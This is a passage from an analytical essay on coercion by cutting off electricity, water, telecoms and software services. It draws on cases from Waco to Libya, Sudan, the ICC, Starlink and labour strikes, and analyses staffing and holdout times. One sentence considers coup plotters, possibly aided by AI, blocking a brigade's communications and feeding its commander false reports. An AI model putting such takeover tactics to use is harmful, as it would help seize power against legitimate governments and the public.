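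The siege of the Branch Davidians, a religious group near Waco, Texas, shows that cutting off power to a chosen building can discourage the people inside from cooperating if it is badly timed. On 12 March 1993 two members came out, as the FBI had been asking, and that night the FBI permanently cut off the electricity. Its negotiators objected that this punished the group for cooperating, according to the Justice Department's *Report to the Deputy Attorney General on the Events at Waco, Texas* (1993). Seven more people left on 21 March, and the FBI responded by playing loud music through the night. The last member to leave voluntarily came out two days later. The siege ended on 19 April with a tear-gas assault and a fire in which more than 70 people died. The timing of the power cut was probably not decisive, because the leader, David Koresh, had other reasons to stay, including the charges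 he faced, but it can only have made the FBI's promises harder to believe.

Indian farmers had been camping on roads into Delhi since November 2020 to demand the repeal of three new farm laws. On 28 January 2021, two days after a march into the city turned violent, officials cut off electricity and water at the camp in Ghazipur, ordered the farmers to leave and sent in a large police force. Rakesh Tikait, one of the farmers' leaders, wept on television and said he would drink only water that farmers brought from their villages. Thousands more farmers set out for Ghazipur that night, and the police withdrew. The Delhi government, run by an opposition party, sent water tankers.

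Each farmer could escape that cutoff by going home, but it still failed. The farmers believed that the laws threatened their livelihoods, so they had a strong reason to stay. The cutoff also did them fairly little harm, since they had brought food and tractors and could get water from sympathisers. The camps remained until December, after the government had repealed the laws.

| Case | Demand | Could a person escape by complying? | Result |
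|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit, 2014 | Pay the water bill | Yes | More than half soon paid or agreed a plan |
| Los Angeles, 2020 | Stop holding parties | Probably | Unclear, because the city also brought charges |
| Waco, 1993 | Come out and surrender | Yes, but those still inside lost power | Most stayed |
| Ghazipur, 2021 | Abandon the protest | Yes | More protesters came |

These cases differ in too many ways to measure the effect of precision, but they suggest that precision helps most when the demand is small and someone can easily check who has met it.

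### Families, neighbours and mistakes

An electricity meter serves an address, so switching one off to target a striking nurse also cuts power to the parents and children who live with her. If she moves in with a friend, she has power again but her family still doesn't. In some older blocks of flats, one meter serves the whole building. A phone company can come closer to targeting one person, as with Iran's privileged SIM cards.

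Cutting power can also kill people who depend on medical equipment. A hospital usually has generators, but a patient with a ventilator or an oxygen machine at home may have only a few hours of battery power. To spare these patients, the authorities need an accurate list of where they live. When operators cut power by feeder, they often spare whole streets to keep one important building supplied. Anderson and Fuloria noted that homes on the same line as a doctor's surgery or a police station escape their share of planned cuts.

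Neighbours can also undo a selective cutoff, unlike a blackout, because they still have electricity and can sometimes share it with just an extension cable. In Soweto, in South Africa, the state power company Eskom was disconnecting about 20,000 households a month in 2001 for unpaid bills. Anthony Egan and Alex Wafer (2004) report in *The Soweto Electricity Crisis Committee* that activists with some electrical training reconnected more than 3,000 households in six months. Eskom suspended the disconnections that October. To stop the reconnections, it would have had to send inspectors back to the same houses, probably with guards.

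Mistakes would be common if the authorities relied on guesses about who was disobeying. Suppose a city has a million homes, 10,000 of them with someone on strike, and officials have a method that correctly identifies 95% of the strikers' homes but wrongly flags 5% of the others. They would disconnect 9,500 homes correctly and 49,500 by mistake, so 84% of the disconnected homes would have no one on strike.

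Residents would still have an incentive to obey, because a striker's home would have a 95% chance of losing power and anyone else's a 5% chance. But they wouldn't know those probabilities, and may conclude that the cutoff is random because most of the people they know who lost power were not on strike. The officials would also have angered almost 50,000 households that had given them no trouble.

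The authorities would then have to keep checking who has complied, because a striker who returns to work will expect the power back promptly. They can check a few demands with the meter, which records whether a family has kept to an electricity quota. Detailed readings can also reveal some of the appliances in use and roughly when people eat or shower. They don't show whether a nurse has gone back to her ward, though the hospital could report her return if its managers cooperate. For a demand such as giving up a fugitive, the authorities would probably still need informers, and the informers Kalyvas studied in Greece talked only when armed men were near enough to protect them.

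## Pressure on governments, courts, companies and armed forces

An institution such as a court or a company is in some ways easier to coerce than a population. Its leaders can concede on its behalf, and outsiders can usually tell whether they have. It also works from a few known buildings and has deadlines, so a one-day power cut that a family might cope with could make a parliament miss a vote.

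Institutions can prepare for outages in ways that most families can't. US federal rules have required agencies to be able to resume essential work at another site within 12 hours and continue it for up to 30 days. The US Army tells its bases to be able to supply critical missions with energy and water for at least 14 days. Estonia keeps copies of its most important government records in a data centre in Luxembourg. Institutions also have lawyers, allies and, in some cases, weapons.

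How long an institution is out of action depends on how long its backup lasts and how fast it finds a substitute. If a court's generator runs for 10 hours and moving to another building takes 34 hours from the start of the outage, the court loses 24 hours. That can make it miss a deadline only if the deadline falls within those 24 hours, and an attacker who wants to change a ruling has to convince the judges that he can keep the court shut for much longer.

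### Closing Tripoli's water to free a prisoner

The Great Man-Made River, a network of buried pipes, carries groundwater from beneath the Sahara to Tripoli and other Libyan cities. Armed groups along the route have repeatedly shut it off to force the release of prisoners.

In October 2017 the Special Deterrence Force, a militia that runs a prison in Tripoli, was holding Mabrouk Ahnish, who led an armed group loyal to the former dictator Muammar Gaddafi. The Libya Observer reported that his brother had filmed an ultimatum inside the control room at the Hasawna wells, threatening that Ahnish's followers would burn down the water system and close the gas pipelines unless the militia freed him within 72 hours. His followers cut off Tripoli's water that month and attacked the control rooms again in late November. The militia still held Ahnish, according to *Ahnish’s militiamen again threaten Tripoli’s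 water* (Ash, 2017).

In April 2020 fighters stormed a control station at Shwerif, 350 kilometres from Tripoli, and threatened the workers until they turned off the city's water (The New Arab's *Libyan armed group cuts off water to Tripoli residents*). The fighters wanted the authorities to release members of their families. Yacoub El Hillo, the UN's humanitarian coordinator in Libya, wrote that after almost a week more than two million people were still without water and mediation had not worked (*Statement by Yacoub El Hillo, Humanitarian Coordinator in Libya*, 2020).

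In August 2021, gunmen threatening sabotage entered several water distribution centres in Libya and gave the authorities 72 hours to free Abdullah al-Senussi, Gaddafi's brother-in-law. *Swathes of Libya without water after sabotage threats* reports that the water authority then shut off the supply itself, presumably to protect its equipment. Senussi stayed in prison.

None of these reports gives the number of gunmen, but a couple of dozen could probably hold a control room and frighten its technicians. The gunmen could do this because Libya was divided. Shwerif was in territory held by forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, who was then attacking Tripoli, so the Tripoli government couldn't simply send police.

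The gunmen's water cutoff hurt two million residents who had no way to free a prisoner held by a militia, while the militia's own loss (L in the condition for complying) was small. Freeing the prisoner would also have encouraged other groups to cut off the water. Still, The North Africa Journal notes that the group at Shwerif had cut it off several times before, so it may have won smaller concessions that nobody announced.

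### Sudan's data centres, February 2024

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, had been at war since April 2023. The army-backed government had moved to Port Sudan on the Red Sea. According to Radio Dabanga's *Communications blackout continues in large parts of Sudan*, the RSF held the main data centres of all three big mobile operators in Khartoum.

On 2 February 2024 two of Sudan's telecoms operators, MTN and Sudani, went offline. Global Voices reports that the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) had shut down their switchboards, sabotaged equipment belonging to a third operator, Zain, and threatened to destroy more. Four industry sources told Reuters that the RSF completed the blackout on 7 February (Dubai Eye's *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout*). Sudan Tribune's *RSF shut down Sudan's telecoms network* (2024) reports that Zain's chief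 executive also blamed the RSF, which denied it and accused the army. The industry's account is more convincing because the RSF controlled the operators' buildings.

Digital-rights groups reported that the RSF wanted the companies to reconnect Darfur, which it largely controlled and where many people had been offline for months. By denying that it had caused the blackout, the RSF gave up the chance to promise publicly to end it.

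The army's side soon found a substitute in a temporary data centre in Port Sudan, which brought Sudani back on 12 February (Sudan Tribune's *Sudan’s internet partially restored* (2024)), with service returning first in areas the army controlled. Within ten days the RSF had lost much of its hold over the government's communications. Civilians, many of whom had relied on mobile payments, fared worse. In parts of Khartoum, people paid a 30% commission to turn a bank transfer into cash. Two months after the blackout, MTN was still down across the country, according to the Internet Society's *Telcos Struggle to Restore Mobile Coverage Two Months After Internet Blackout*.

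The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) were able to reach the data centres only because they had tens of thousands of fighters and had captured much of Sudan's capital, even though a few engineers under guard could have shut the centres down.

### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. That May, *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) reported that Khan had lost access to his email and that banks had frozen his accounts. He moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss email service.

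Microsoft (2025) said it had never suspended services to the court, although many people concluded that it had. It said it had been in touch with the ICC throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". Both statements can be true, since Khan could lose his account while his colleagues kept theirs. It is less clear who disconnected him. The British parliament's Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records a Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, telling MPs that the ICC had made the decision. Martin Wrigley, an MP, objected that Microsoft had cut Khan off because it had to follow the sanctions, and Milward replied that the court switches its own users on and off. One administrator can disable an account. Whoever disabled Khan's, the pressure came from American law, under which anyone who provides services to a sanctioned person can face up to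 20 years in prison.

According to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, the sanctions slowed the prosecutor's office for some months as staff tried to work out what was still legal, but investigations continued. The lost email account probably mattered less than this uncertainty and the frozen money.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that the United States wanted the International Criminal Court to drop its investigations of Israeli leaders, formally end an inquiry into American troops in Afghanistan, and amend its founding treaty so that it could not prosecute Trump or his senior officials. Only the member states, not the court's leaders, can amend the treaty. Two thirds of them would have to adopt the amendment, and seven eighths would have to ratify it.

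To reduce its dependence on Microsoft, the ICC copied evidence in case the company had to stop working with it, and in October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. By 25 September 2026, about 19 months after the sanctions on Khan, it no longer used Microsoft software (Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026)). European substitutes may also be unreliable. That same month CNews, a Russian trade publication, reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, had dropped the court for fear of American sanctions.

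*‘Piece by piece’* (Quell, 2026) reports that the United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court on 9 October and gave American businesses six months to end their ties with it. A Treasury licence issued the same day, with no end date, reportedly lets American technology firms keep supplying the court with business software, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (Sputnik, 2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a Dutch newspaper report. If that is right, the United States has held back the measure most likely to stop the court's daily work, perhaps to protect American companies' sales.

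Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the campaign to "dismantle the ICC, piece by piece" would continue until Americans were no longer under threat (*The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026)). This is a poor way to coerce judges, because they have nothing to gain by dropping a case if they expect Washington to dismantle the court whatever they do.

### A refinery locked out of its own data

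Nayara Energy owns about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of Nayara. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended services to the company within days. Nayara said it had lost access to its own data and to products it had fully paid for (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). Indian newspapers reported that Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian company.

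Nayara also sued Microsoft. The Delhi High Court issued a notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. WorldECR (2025) reported Nayara's claim that the court had disposed of the case in its favour. However, Thyagarajan, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, describes a withdrawal, so the judge probably never decided whether the suspension was lawful. Microsoft said it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU (Lokmat Times, *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case*, 2025).

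The lawsuit seems to have worked because Microsoft has a large business in India that an Indian court could reach. The RSF and the gunmen at Shwerif had no such business for a court to reach.

Nayara cut output at its refinery that month because it had run short of storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). The shipping problem was evidently more urgent than the loss of software. Microsoft's suspension of services was not coercion, since Microsoft asked nothing of Nayara and was trying to obey the sanctions.

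### Starlink at the front

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in September 2022. Staff reportedly disabled at least a hundred terminals from another continent. Ukrainian soldiers lost contact with their drones, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

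Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink unless Ukraine gave the United States access to its minerals. Musk said the report was false. Ukraine signed a minerals agreement in April, but it was under so much other American pressure that this threat alone, if anyone made it, can't explain the agreement.

The United States put plainer pressure on Ukraine in March 2025, when it stopped sending weapons and sharing intelligence after Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in public. About a week later, on 11 March, Ukraine accepted the American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed both. Like Britain at Suez, Ukraine was a dependent ally facing a limited demand.

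The largest known Starlink cutoff affected Russian troops. They used terminals smuggled in through third countries, and by late 2025 they were fitting them to drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the front, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Ukraine's defence minister asked SpaceX to stop this. The ministry drew up a list of approved terminals, and in early February 2026 SpaceX switched off the rest in Ukraine. It also imposed a speed limit as part of the same measures, according to *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’* (Post, 2026).

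The cutoff was precise. OSW reported that, according to an adviser to the ministry, nearly all Ukrainian users had registered in time. Registration must have taken far more work than the cutoff itself, because somebody had to identify terminals spread across a whole army.

After the communications cutoff, a Russian soldier complained on an intercepted channel that his side had only "radios, cables and pigeons" left (Naber (2026), *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline*). The Institute for the Study of War judged that the cutoff was already weakening Russian attacks on Ukrainian supply lines. A BBC report carried by The Star (2026) relays a Ukrainian claim, which is hard to verify, that Russia lost half its offensive capacity. The Insider's *No connection* reports that Ukraine then retook more than 200 square kilometres in its most successful offensive since the summer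 of 2023. The cutoff probably helped, but only because Ukrainian troops were there to attack while the Russians were in disarray.

By 9 February Russia was sending large numbers of its own satellite terminals to the front. These were a partial replacement at best, and Russian units were still looking for better ones later that month. The cutoff was incapacitation rather than coercion, because neither SpaceX nor Ukraine had offered to reconnect the units in return for anything.

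Suppliers sometimes cut off an armed force on their own initiative. In September 2025, Microsoft announced that it was disabling some cloud storage and AI services used by Israel's defence ministry (Microsoft, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The announcement followed a report in *The Guardian* that an Israeli intelligence unit was using the services to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. *The Guardian* later reported that the unit had moved the data within days of the first article, weeks before the cutoff.

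| Target | Demand | Known result | Replacement or restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities in Tripoli, April 2020 | Release relatives | No release in the first week | None in the first week |
| Sudan's army-backed government, 2024 | Reconnect Darfur, reportedly | Refused or ignored | One network after 10 days |
| ICC, from 2025 | Drop cases and change the treaty | No treaty change | New email at once, new office software in about 19 months |
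| Nayara, 2025 | None | Sued | Service back within 12 days |
| Russian units, 2026 | None | Lost some ground | Partial, from about a week |

### When one branch of a state cuts off another

A president, general or minister often controls the services that a rival part of the state depends on. Russia has tried cutting off such services to coerce a president and a parliament.

On 18 August 1991 senior Soviet officials cut the phone lines to Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea and demanded that he approve a state of emergency or hand over power. He refused. The plotters left phones working in the Russian parliament building in Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin organised resistance, and the coup collapsed three days later.

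In September 1993 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, dissolved parliament and had the electricity, phones and hot water cut off in its building. Yeltsin controlled every utility the deputies used, but the cutoff did not force them all out. Many stayed inside by candlelight and voted to remove him from office. The standoff ended on 4 October, when army tanks shelled the building and troops stormed it.

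Both cutoffs lasted long enough for the people inside to obey, but they didn't. A cutoff lasting minutes or hours could still decide a vote. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Just after 1 am, the 190 members who had got in voted unanimously to end martial law. Security footage that opposition lawmakers later released shows soldiers cutting power to part of the basement about five minutes after the vote, for nearly six minutes. If they had blacked out the chamber an hour earlier, the members might have had to find torches and vote by a show of hands while more soldiers arrived. Darkness would not have persuaded anyone to support martial law, but the delay could have mattered a great deal.

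Cutoffs can also disrupt courts. If a ministry disables a court's filing system on the last day for challenging an election result, lawyers may miss the deadline. But a judge can extend the deadline, accept papers by hand or hold a hearing in another building. If the judge issues a ruling, the cutoff gives the police no new reason to ignore it.

Provincial governments are harder to paralyse, because a governor usually has local police, radio stations and offices in many towns. Cutting off the internet could hide events in the capital for a day or so, but getting a governor to resign or collect taxes for a new regime would take sustained pressure. Tigray's leaders held out through almost two years of siege.

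Coup plotters, with or without AI, might only need to confuse a loyal brigade enough to keep it in its barracks until morning. If they block its communications and send its commander a false report that the president has fled, he may decide to wait. But he may also have radios, fuel and standing orders to defend the capital, and he could take the silence as a sign that something is wrong. Cutting off his soldiers' pay or food would work far too slowly and would give armed people a grievance.

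### When the rival can retaliate

In the examples so far, one side controls the supply, but often each side controls something the other needs. Georgia controls the dam of the Enguri hydroelectric plant, but the turbines are in Abkhazia, which broke away in a war in the early 1990s. Neither side can run the plant without the other, and they have shared its electricity for three decades without settling the conflict.

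Tripoli gets water from wells in southern Libya and has more say than the south over electricity. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Libya* describes an armed group that forced technicians to cut power to those wells because it wanted scheduled power cuts shared more fairly. Negotiations ended the cutoff. The group's demand was limited, and the authorities in Tripoli could meet it by changing the schedule of power cuts.

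A larger Libyan dispute in 2024 ended in a compromise. After leaders in Tripoli tried to replace the governor of the central bank, the rival government in the east announced on 26 August that it was shutting down the oilfields, whose income pays salaries on both sides. A month later the two governments agreed on a new governor, and oil production resumed in early October. The east did not get the old governor back, but it stopped Tripoli from choosing his successor alone. The east also had Haftar's troops around the oilfields, so its pressure was backed by ground forces.

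The side that can do less damage may still win if it values the outcome more. Suppose a president cuts off a province's internet, and the province responds by withholding hydroelectric power. The province loses 10 units a day and the president loses 6. If the province values its autonomy at 100, it can hold out for 10 days before its losses exceed that value. If the president values winning at only 30, he reaches that point after 5 days, even though he loses less each day.

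Backup systems affect how long each side can hold out. If the president has enough diesel to run the capital's essential services for a week with little hardship, he can last about 12 days and the province will probably give in first. Each side therefore has a reason to hide how much fuel it has, which makes it easier for them to start a contest that one of them would have avoided if it had known the other's reserves. The president also depends on people who may not want to take part in the contest, and strikes by utility workers have brought down governments.

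## The operators and repair crews whose cooperation is needed

Six operators and a supervisor manage the flow of electricity in New York State at any given moment, according to *A Select Few* by NYISO, the state's grid operator. Local utilities work many of the switches themselves, but seven people is still very few for a state of about 20 million. In Britain, a single control centre remotely operates more than 300 substations and 7,000 kilometres of overhead line, according to National Grid's *Our control centre*.

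The full staff is larger because somebody has to fill each seat day and night. Ferraro (2025) describes the rota at Swissgrid, Switzerland's grid company, where each operator works seven early, seven midday and seven night shifts every eight weeks. Eight weeks contain 56 nights, so each seat takes eight people. At that rate, New York's seven seats would need 56. Begley's older count, in *How do you replace the retiring experts?*, was only about 80 people in the critical control-room jobs of an operator that oversaw the grid in 15 American states and the Canadian province of Manitoba. New graduates couldn't start in those jobs straight away, and NYISO's recruits can need several months of training.

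Repairing a damaged network takes many more people. Storm Éowyn cut power to nearly 326,000 homes and businesses in Northern Ireland in January 2025 and damaged the network in roughly 3,000 places (The Irish Post's *No Storm Éowyn compensation for electricity customers in Northern Ireland*). NIE Networks, which runs the region's power lines, soon had more than 1,000 staff working, 700 of them in the field (Echo Live's *Further support for Northern Ireland from London in Storm Éowyn aftermath*). It later raised the total to over 1,400, but 23,500 customers were still without power after six days (The Irish News' *25,000 remain without power as NI regulator warns all customers may foot*), and 400 homes were after ten (Hello Rayo's *Storm Éowyn*). In the Republic of Ireland, ESB Networks (2025) asked other European companies for crews and called skilled retirees back to work.

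Cutting off service by order damages no equipment, so restoring it should take far fewer people than repairing physical damage, but it can still take days. On the night of 23 January 2026, Iran's security council approved reconnecting the internet, and the next day the head of the state telecoms company promised it "today or tomorrow", Malay Mail (2026) reported. Most networks came back on 27 January.

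The table lists who does each job in a cutoff.

| Job | Telecom network | Power grid | Water system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | Engineers on duty at each operator | One control-room shift | Pump operators, or crews who close valves |
| Keep it off | Filter staff, and searchers for satellite terminals | Control room, and patrols against reconnection | Patrols at pumps and valves |
| Supply favoured users | Staff who run the network and its allowlist | Power stations, control room and line crews | Treatment works, pumping stations and tanker drivers |
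| Guard sites | Data centres, exchanges and masts | Power stations and substations | Wells, reservoirs and pumping stations |
| Restore | Network engineers, and crews to refuel masts | Control room, power stations and line crews | Pump operators, pipe flushers and laboratory staff |

Supplying favoured users probably takes the most skilled staff. Operators can black out a whole city by opening a few switches and leaving them open, but keeping power on in the barracks, ministries and hospitals requires people to run power stations, deliver their fuel, match supply to demand and mend the lines. An internet allowlist is likewise useless to the people on it unless engineers keep the network running.

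### Refusing to switch off and refusing to work

An operator who refuses to switch off a network may delay the cutoff, but switching it off takes so few people that a government can often find someone else to do it. When the chief executive of the mobile operator Irancell reportedly resisted Iran's shutdown order in January 2026, the authorities removed him without telling MTN, Irancell's South African part-owner (Bloomberg's *MTN's Iran troubles deepen with CEO ousted over shutdown delay* (2026)), and the country stayed offline.

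A strike can't restore a service that has already been cut off, but it can deprive the coercer's own offices and troops of power, fuel or communications. It can also leave him unable to restore the service to people who comply, which raises s, the chance of being cut off even after giving in. The strikes in Berlin, Northern Ireland, Iran and Myanmar show how much difference this can make to a government that has soldiers but depends on technicians to run its services.

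### Berlin, March 1920

On 13 March 1920 a paramilitary brigade of about 5,000 men marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor. Army commanders would not fire on the brigade, and the elected government fled the city. Social Democrats and trade unions called a general strike, and as many as 12 million people across Germany joined it. Berlin's trams and newspapers stopped, and much of the city lost gas, electricity and water. Kapp gave up on 17 March, and the coup was over by the next day.

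The strike made it very hard for Kapp to govern, but senior officials also refused his orders, and the central bank would not give him money. Much of the army was waiting to see who would win. The coup might have failed without the blackout, though perhaps more slowly.

The strike was also hard to end. The unions kept it going for several days after Kapp left to win concessions from the returning government. In the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, workers formed an army of at least 50,000. Government troops killed more than 1,000 of them before the uprising ended in early April.

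### Northern Ireland, May 1974

In 1974 Northern Ireland had a new executive in which unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, shared power with Irish nationalists. The Ulster Workers' Council (UWC), a group of Protestant trade unionists allied with loyalist paramilitaries, opposed power-sharing and a planned Council of Ireland that would give the Irish Republic a role. The UWC called a general strike for 15 May.

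Many people went to work that morning. But four-hour power cuts had begun at 7 am, and by lunchtime several large factories had closed for lack of electricity, according to The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers’ Council strike*. So a few power workers could send home thousands who had not chosen to strike.

By the sixth day of the strike, generation had fallen to about a third of normal. The executive had already learned that the army could not run the power stations on its own (Melaugh, *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*). About 40% of the workers at the Coolkeeragh station, most of them Catholic, were reporting for work. But John Hume, the minister responsible for electricity, had heard that if they were allowed to do their jobs, strikers would completely shut Ballylumford, a larger station in a loyalist area (Phoenix, *Debate raged on how to handle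 strikers*, citing the executive's minutes).

The UWC ran a selective cutoff. It published a list of essential services, gave out a telephone number for workers in those services, and issued permits for petrol. When the army took over 21 petrol stations on 27 May, the UWC told the soldiers to supply bread and milk as well, and announced that Ballylumford would close at midnight. The next day the chief executive, Brian Faulkner, and his unionist colleagues resigned. People began returning to work on 29 May, and Britain resumed governing the region directly.

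Power workers had help from paramilitaries, who hijacked vehicles, blocked roads and threatened people who tried to work. Melaugh notes that police often cleared the barricades only after the morning's workers had turned back. Loyalists also killed civilians during the strike, including 33 people in car bombings in the Irish Republic. The executive was also politically weak, because opponents of the agreement had won 11 of Northern Ireland's 12 seats in the British parliament that February.

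It is unclear whether the strike would have succeeded without the roadblocks. But if the strikers had relied on roadblocks alone, the army would have known how to respond. Soldiers could clear streets and drive lorries, but they could not replace the engineers at Ballylumford.

### Iran, 1978–79

Iran's oil workers began striking in September 1978, after months of demonstrations against the Shah. Jafari's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil* describes several waves of strikes. Officials ended the first with concessions, and a second began at the huge Abadan refinery in October. In November, output fell from a normal 5.8 million barrels a day to 1.1 million, according to Resources' *OPEC and the World Oil Market*.

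Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent* put the strikers at 37,000 and the lost revenue at about $60 million a day. Iran had about 3.5 million workers, so roughly 1% of them had stopped most of the country's main source of income. The Harvard Crimson's *Iranians Start Work Stoppage* (1978) reported that the November strike lasted 15 days and cost the treasury more than $1 billion, which roughly fits Time's daily figure.

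Soldiers at two Iranian oilfields made people work at bayonet point, but the workers went on strike by mid-December anyway. When officials threatened to dismiss strikers, more than 6,000 workers quit. Ministries and the armed forces ran short of fuel. Electricity workers joined the strike and blacked out much of Tehran for a few hours on many evenings, often during the state television news.

The strikers' supporters ran short of fuel too. By early January 1979, according to a newspaper report that Jafari cites, Iran was producing only about a quarter of the oil it needed for its own use in winter. Output was roughly 250,000 barrels a day, about 4% of normal, and many people couldn't heat their homes. The strikers accused the government of holding back fuel to turn people against them. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled leader of the opposition, appointed a committee to persuade some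 of them to resume production for Iranian households. This eased the hardship and gave his followers control over the strike. The Shah left on 16 January, and the monarchy fell on 11 February, when the army declared itself neutral.

*Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (Jafari, 2018) argues that the demonstrations alone had not broken the Shah's hold on power and that the oil strikes paralysed the state. The order of events supports this, but the strikes grew out of the demonstrations, and the army was losing its discipline at the same time. The strikes probably hastened the Shah's fall a good deal, but this case is not evidence of what oil workers could have done without crowds in the streets.

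### Myanmar since 2021

After the coup of February 2021, hundreds of thousands of Myanmar's civil servants went on strike. An article on LexBlog cited local estimates that 50–75% of the electricity ministry's staff had joined the strike by spring. Millions of customers also stopped paying their electricity bills. The National Unity Government, which opposes the army, said that 98% of customers in the Yangon region were refusing to pay and that the boycott had cost the army about $1 billion in seven months (Radio Free Asia's *Electricity Bill Boycott Denies Myanmar Military US $1 Billion in Power Revenues*). The National Unity Government had an incentive to publish high figures, and some of the customers it counted may have just been late in paying.

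The strike did not quickly cut off the power. Myanmar's operating capacity reached a record 3,997 megawatts in May 2021, three months after the coup, according to the World Bank. Perhaps estimates of the strike's size were too high, or many strikers worked in offices. By early 2024, capacity had fallen back to its 2015–16 level. The World Bank blames much of the decline on the departure of foreign investors. Zaw Yan, an engineer, told Radio Free Asia that the strike and the difficulty of importing spare parts for power stations were also to blame.

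The army responded to the boycott by disconnecting some households, then sending soldiers with the electricity company's collectors. Soldiers also guarded the company's offices, which had become targets for bombs, according to Frontier Myanmar's *All I want is a shower*. One woman told the journalist Richard Paddock that a soldier had pointed his gun at her and she went straight to the payment office in her pyjamas.

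Few demands are easier to check than paying a bill, and the company could disconnect those who refused. Yet the army felt it needed ground forces at people's doors. One reason may be that long blackouts had made disconnection less of a threat, since a family with power for only a few hours a day has less to lose. The boycott later broke down in the cities but continued in rural areas where the resistance was strong. In one township, a villager told Frontier Myanmar that nobody dared to come and collect payment.

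| Dispute | Length | Service or income lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1920 | Under a week until the coup failed | Much of Berlin's power, gas and water | Coup collapsed |
| Northern Ireland, 1974 | 14 days | About two thirds of generation | Executive resigned |
| Iran, 1978–79 | Five months, in waves | About 96% of oil output by early January | Monarchy fell |
| Myanmar, from 2021 | Years in some villages | About $1 billion in seven months, by the opposition's count | Army stayed in power |

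Myanmar's army could withstand a failing grid better than Kapp or Faulkner could. It had its own generators and income from gas exports, and it was willing to let the public go without power and to kill large numbers of people. Workers who withhold a service have little leverage over a ruler if he and his troops can manage without it.

### Mitchell's argument about coal and oil

In his influential article *Carbon democracy*, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell (2009) explains why a few thousand workers can have so much power, starting with the way coal moved. In the late nineteenth century, industrial countries got most of their energy from a few coalfields, through a small number of railways, canals and ports. Large numbers of workers had to gather at the junctions, and by stopping work there they could halt factories and trains far away. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went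 on strike about three times as often as the average worker in major industries.

Mitchell argues that this power helped workers win the vote and the welfare state, because owners and politicians made concessions to weaken the labour movement. Oil then weakened the workers' power. Underground pressure pushes oil to the surface, so producing the same energy takes fewer workers, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines replace railwaymen. If a strike closes one port, tankers can load at another. After the Second World War, American planners helped move Western Europe from coal to oil, partly to weaken its miners.

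The geographer Mazen Labban (2013), in *Book Review*, objects that Mitchell explains workers' power by pipes and railways instead of political organisation. Miners also had unions, parties and newspapers, which gave them shared demands and a reason to strike together. Labban also finds it inconsistent that Mitchell describes the oil network as hard for workers to disrupt but says that companies and governments repeatedly disrupted it. If so, the workers' weakness must have come from something other than the physical properties of oil.

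Evidence from Iran supports much of this criticism. *Linkages of oil and politics* (2019), also by Jafari, argues that the scale of the 1978–79 strikes is hard to reconcile with the idea that oil prevents workers from mobilising. During the January 2026 protests, The Star's *Iran’s real oil risk is labour strikes, not bombs* (2026) called an oil strike the largest danger to the country's supply, but no strike like that of 1978 followed. Middle East Forum's *Why Iran’s Oil Workers Have Not Struck* attributes this to how the industry now employs people. Many workers are on contracts that employers can end quickly, strikers risk being blacklisted from other projects, and permanent staff have different pay and managers from contract workers. Iran's oil still flows through a few terminals and refineries, so its physical layout can't explain the difference, but the mass shootings of January may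 explain some of it.

Mitchell's account is still useful for identifying who could stop a cutoff. Whether they would depends on how they are organised and what they fear. A government can reduce the risk of refusal by relying on fewer workers or by keeping them divided.

### Occupying, bypassing and sabotaging sites

Some residents may try to occupy the equipment to restore their own service or cut off the coercer's. In 1948 Iraqi oil workers shut down K3, a pumping station where the pipeline from Kirkuk divided, and posted their own guards to stop any fuel from leaving. Mitchell recounts that the company ended the stoppage after two weeks by surrounding the station with machine guns and armoured cars and cutting off the strikers' food. The workers set out to march 250 kilometres to Baghdad, and police caught them on the way.

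The food cutoff at K3 worked, but it needed armed men around the site. Without them, the strikers could have brought in supplies and stayed.

Other residents find a substitute. As the boycott spread in Myanmar, its supporters urged people to buy solar panels and generators, according to Coconuts' *Explosions near electricity offices in Yangon as Myanmar civilians refuse to pay*. Activists in Soweto reconnected their neighbours. To stop this, a coercer has to search homes or control what shops sell and what crosses the border.

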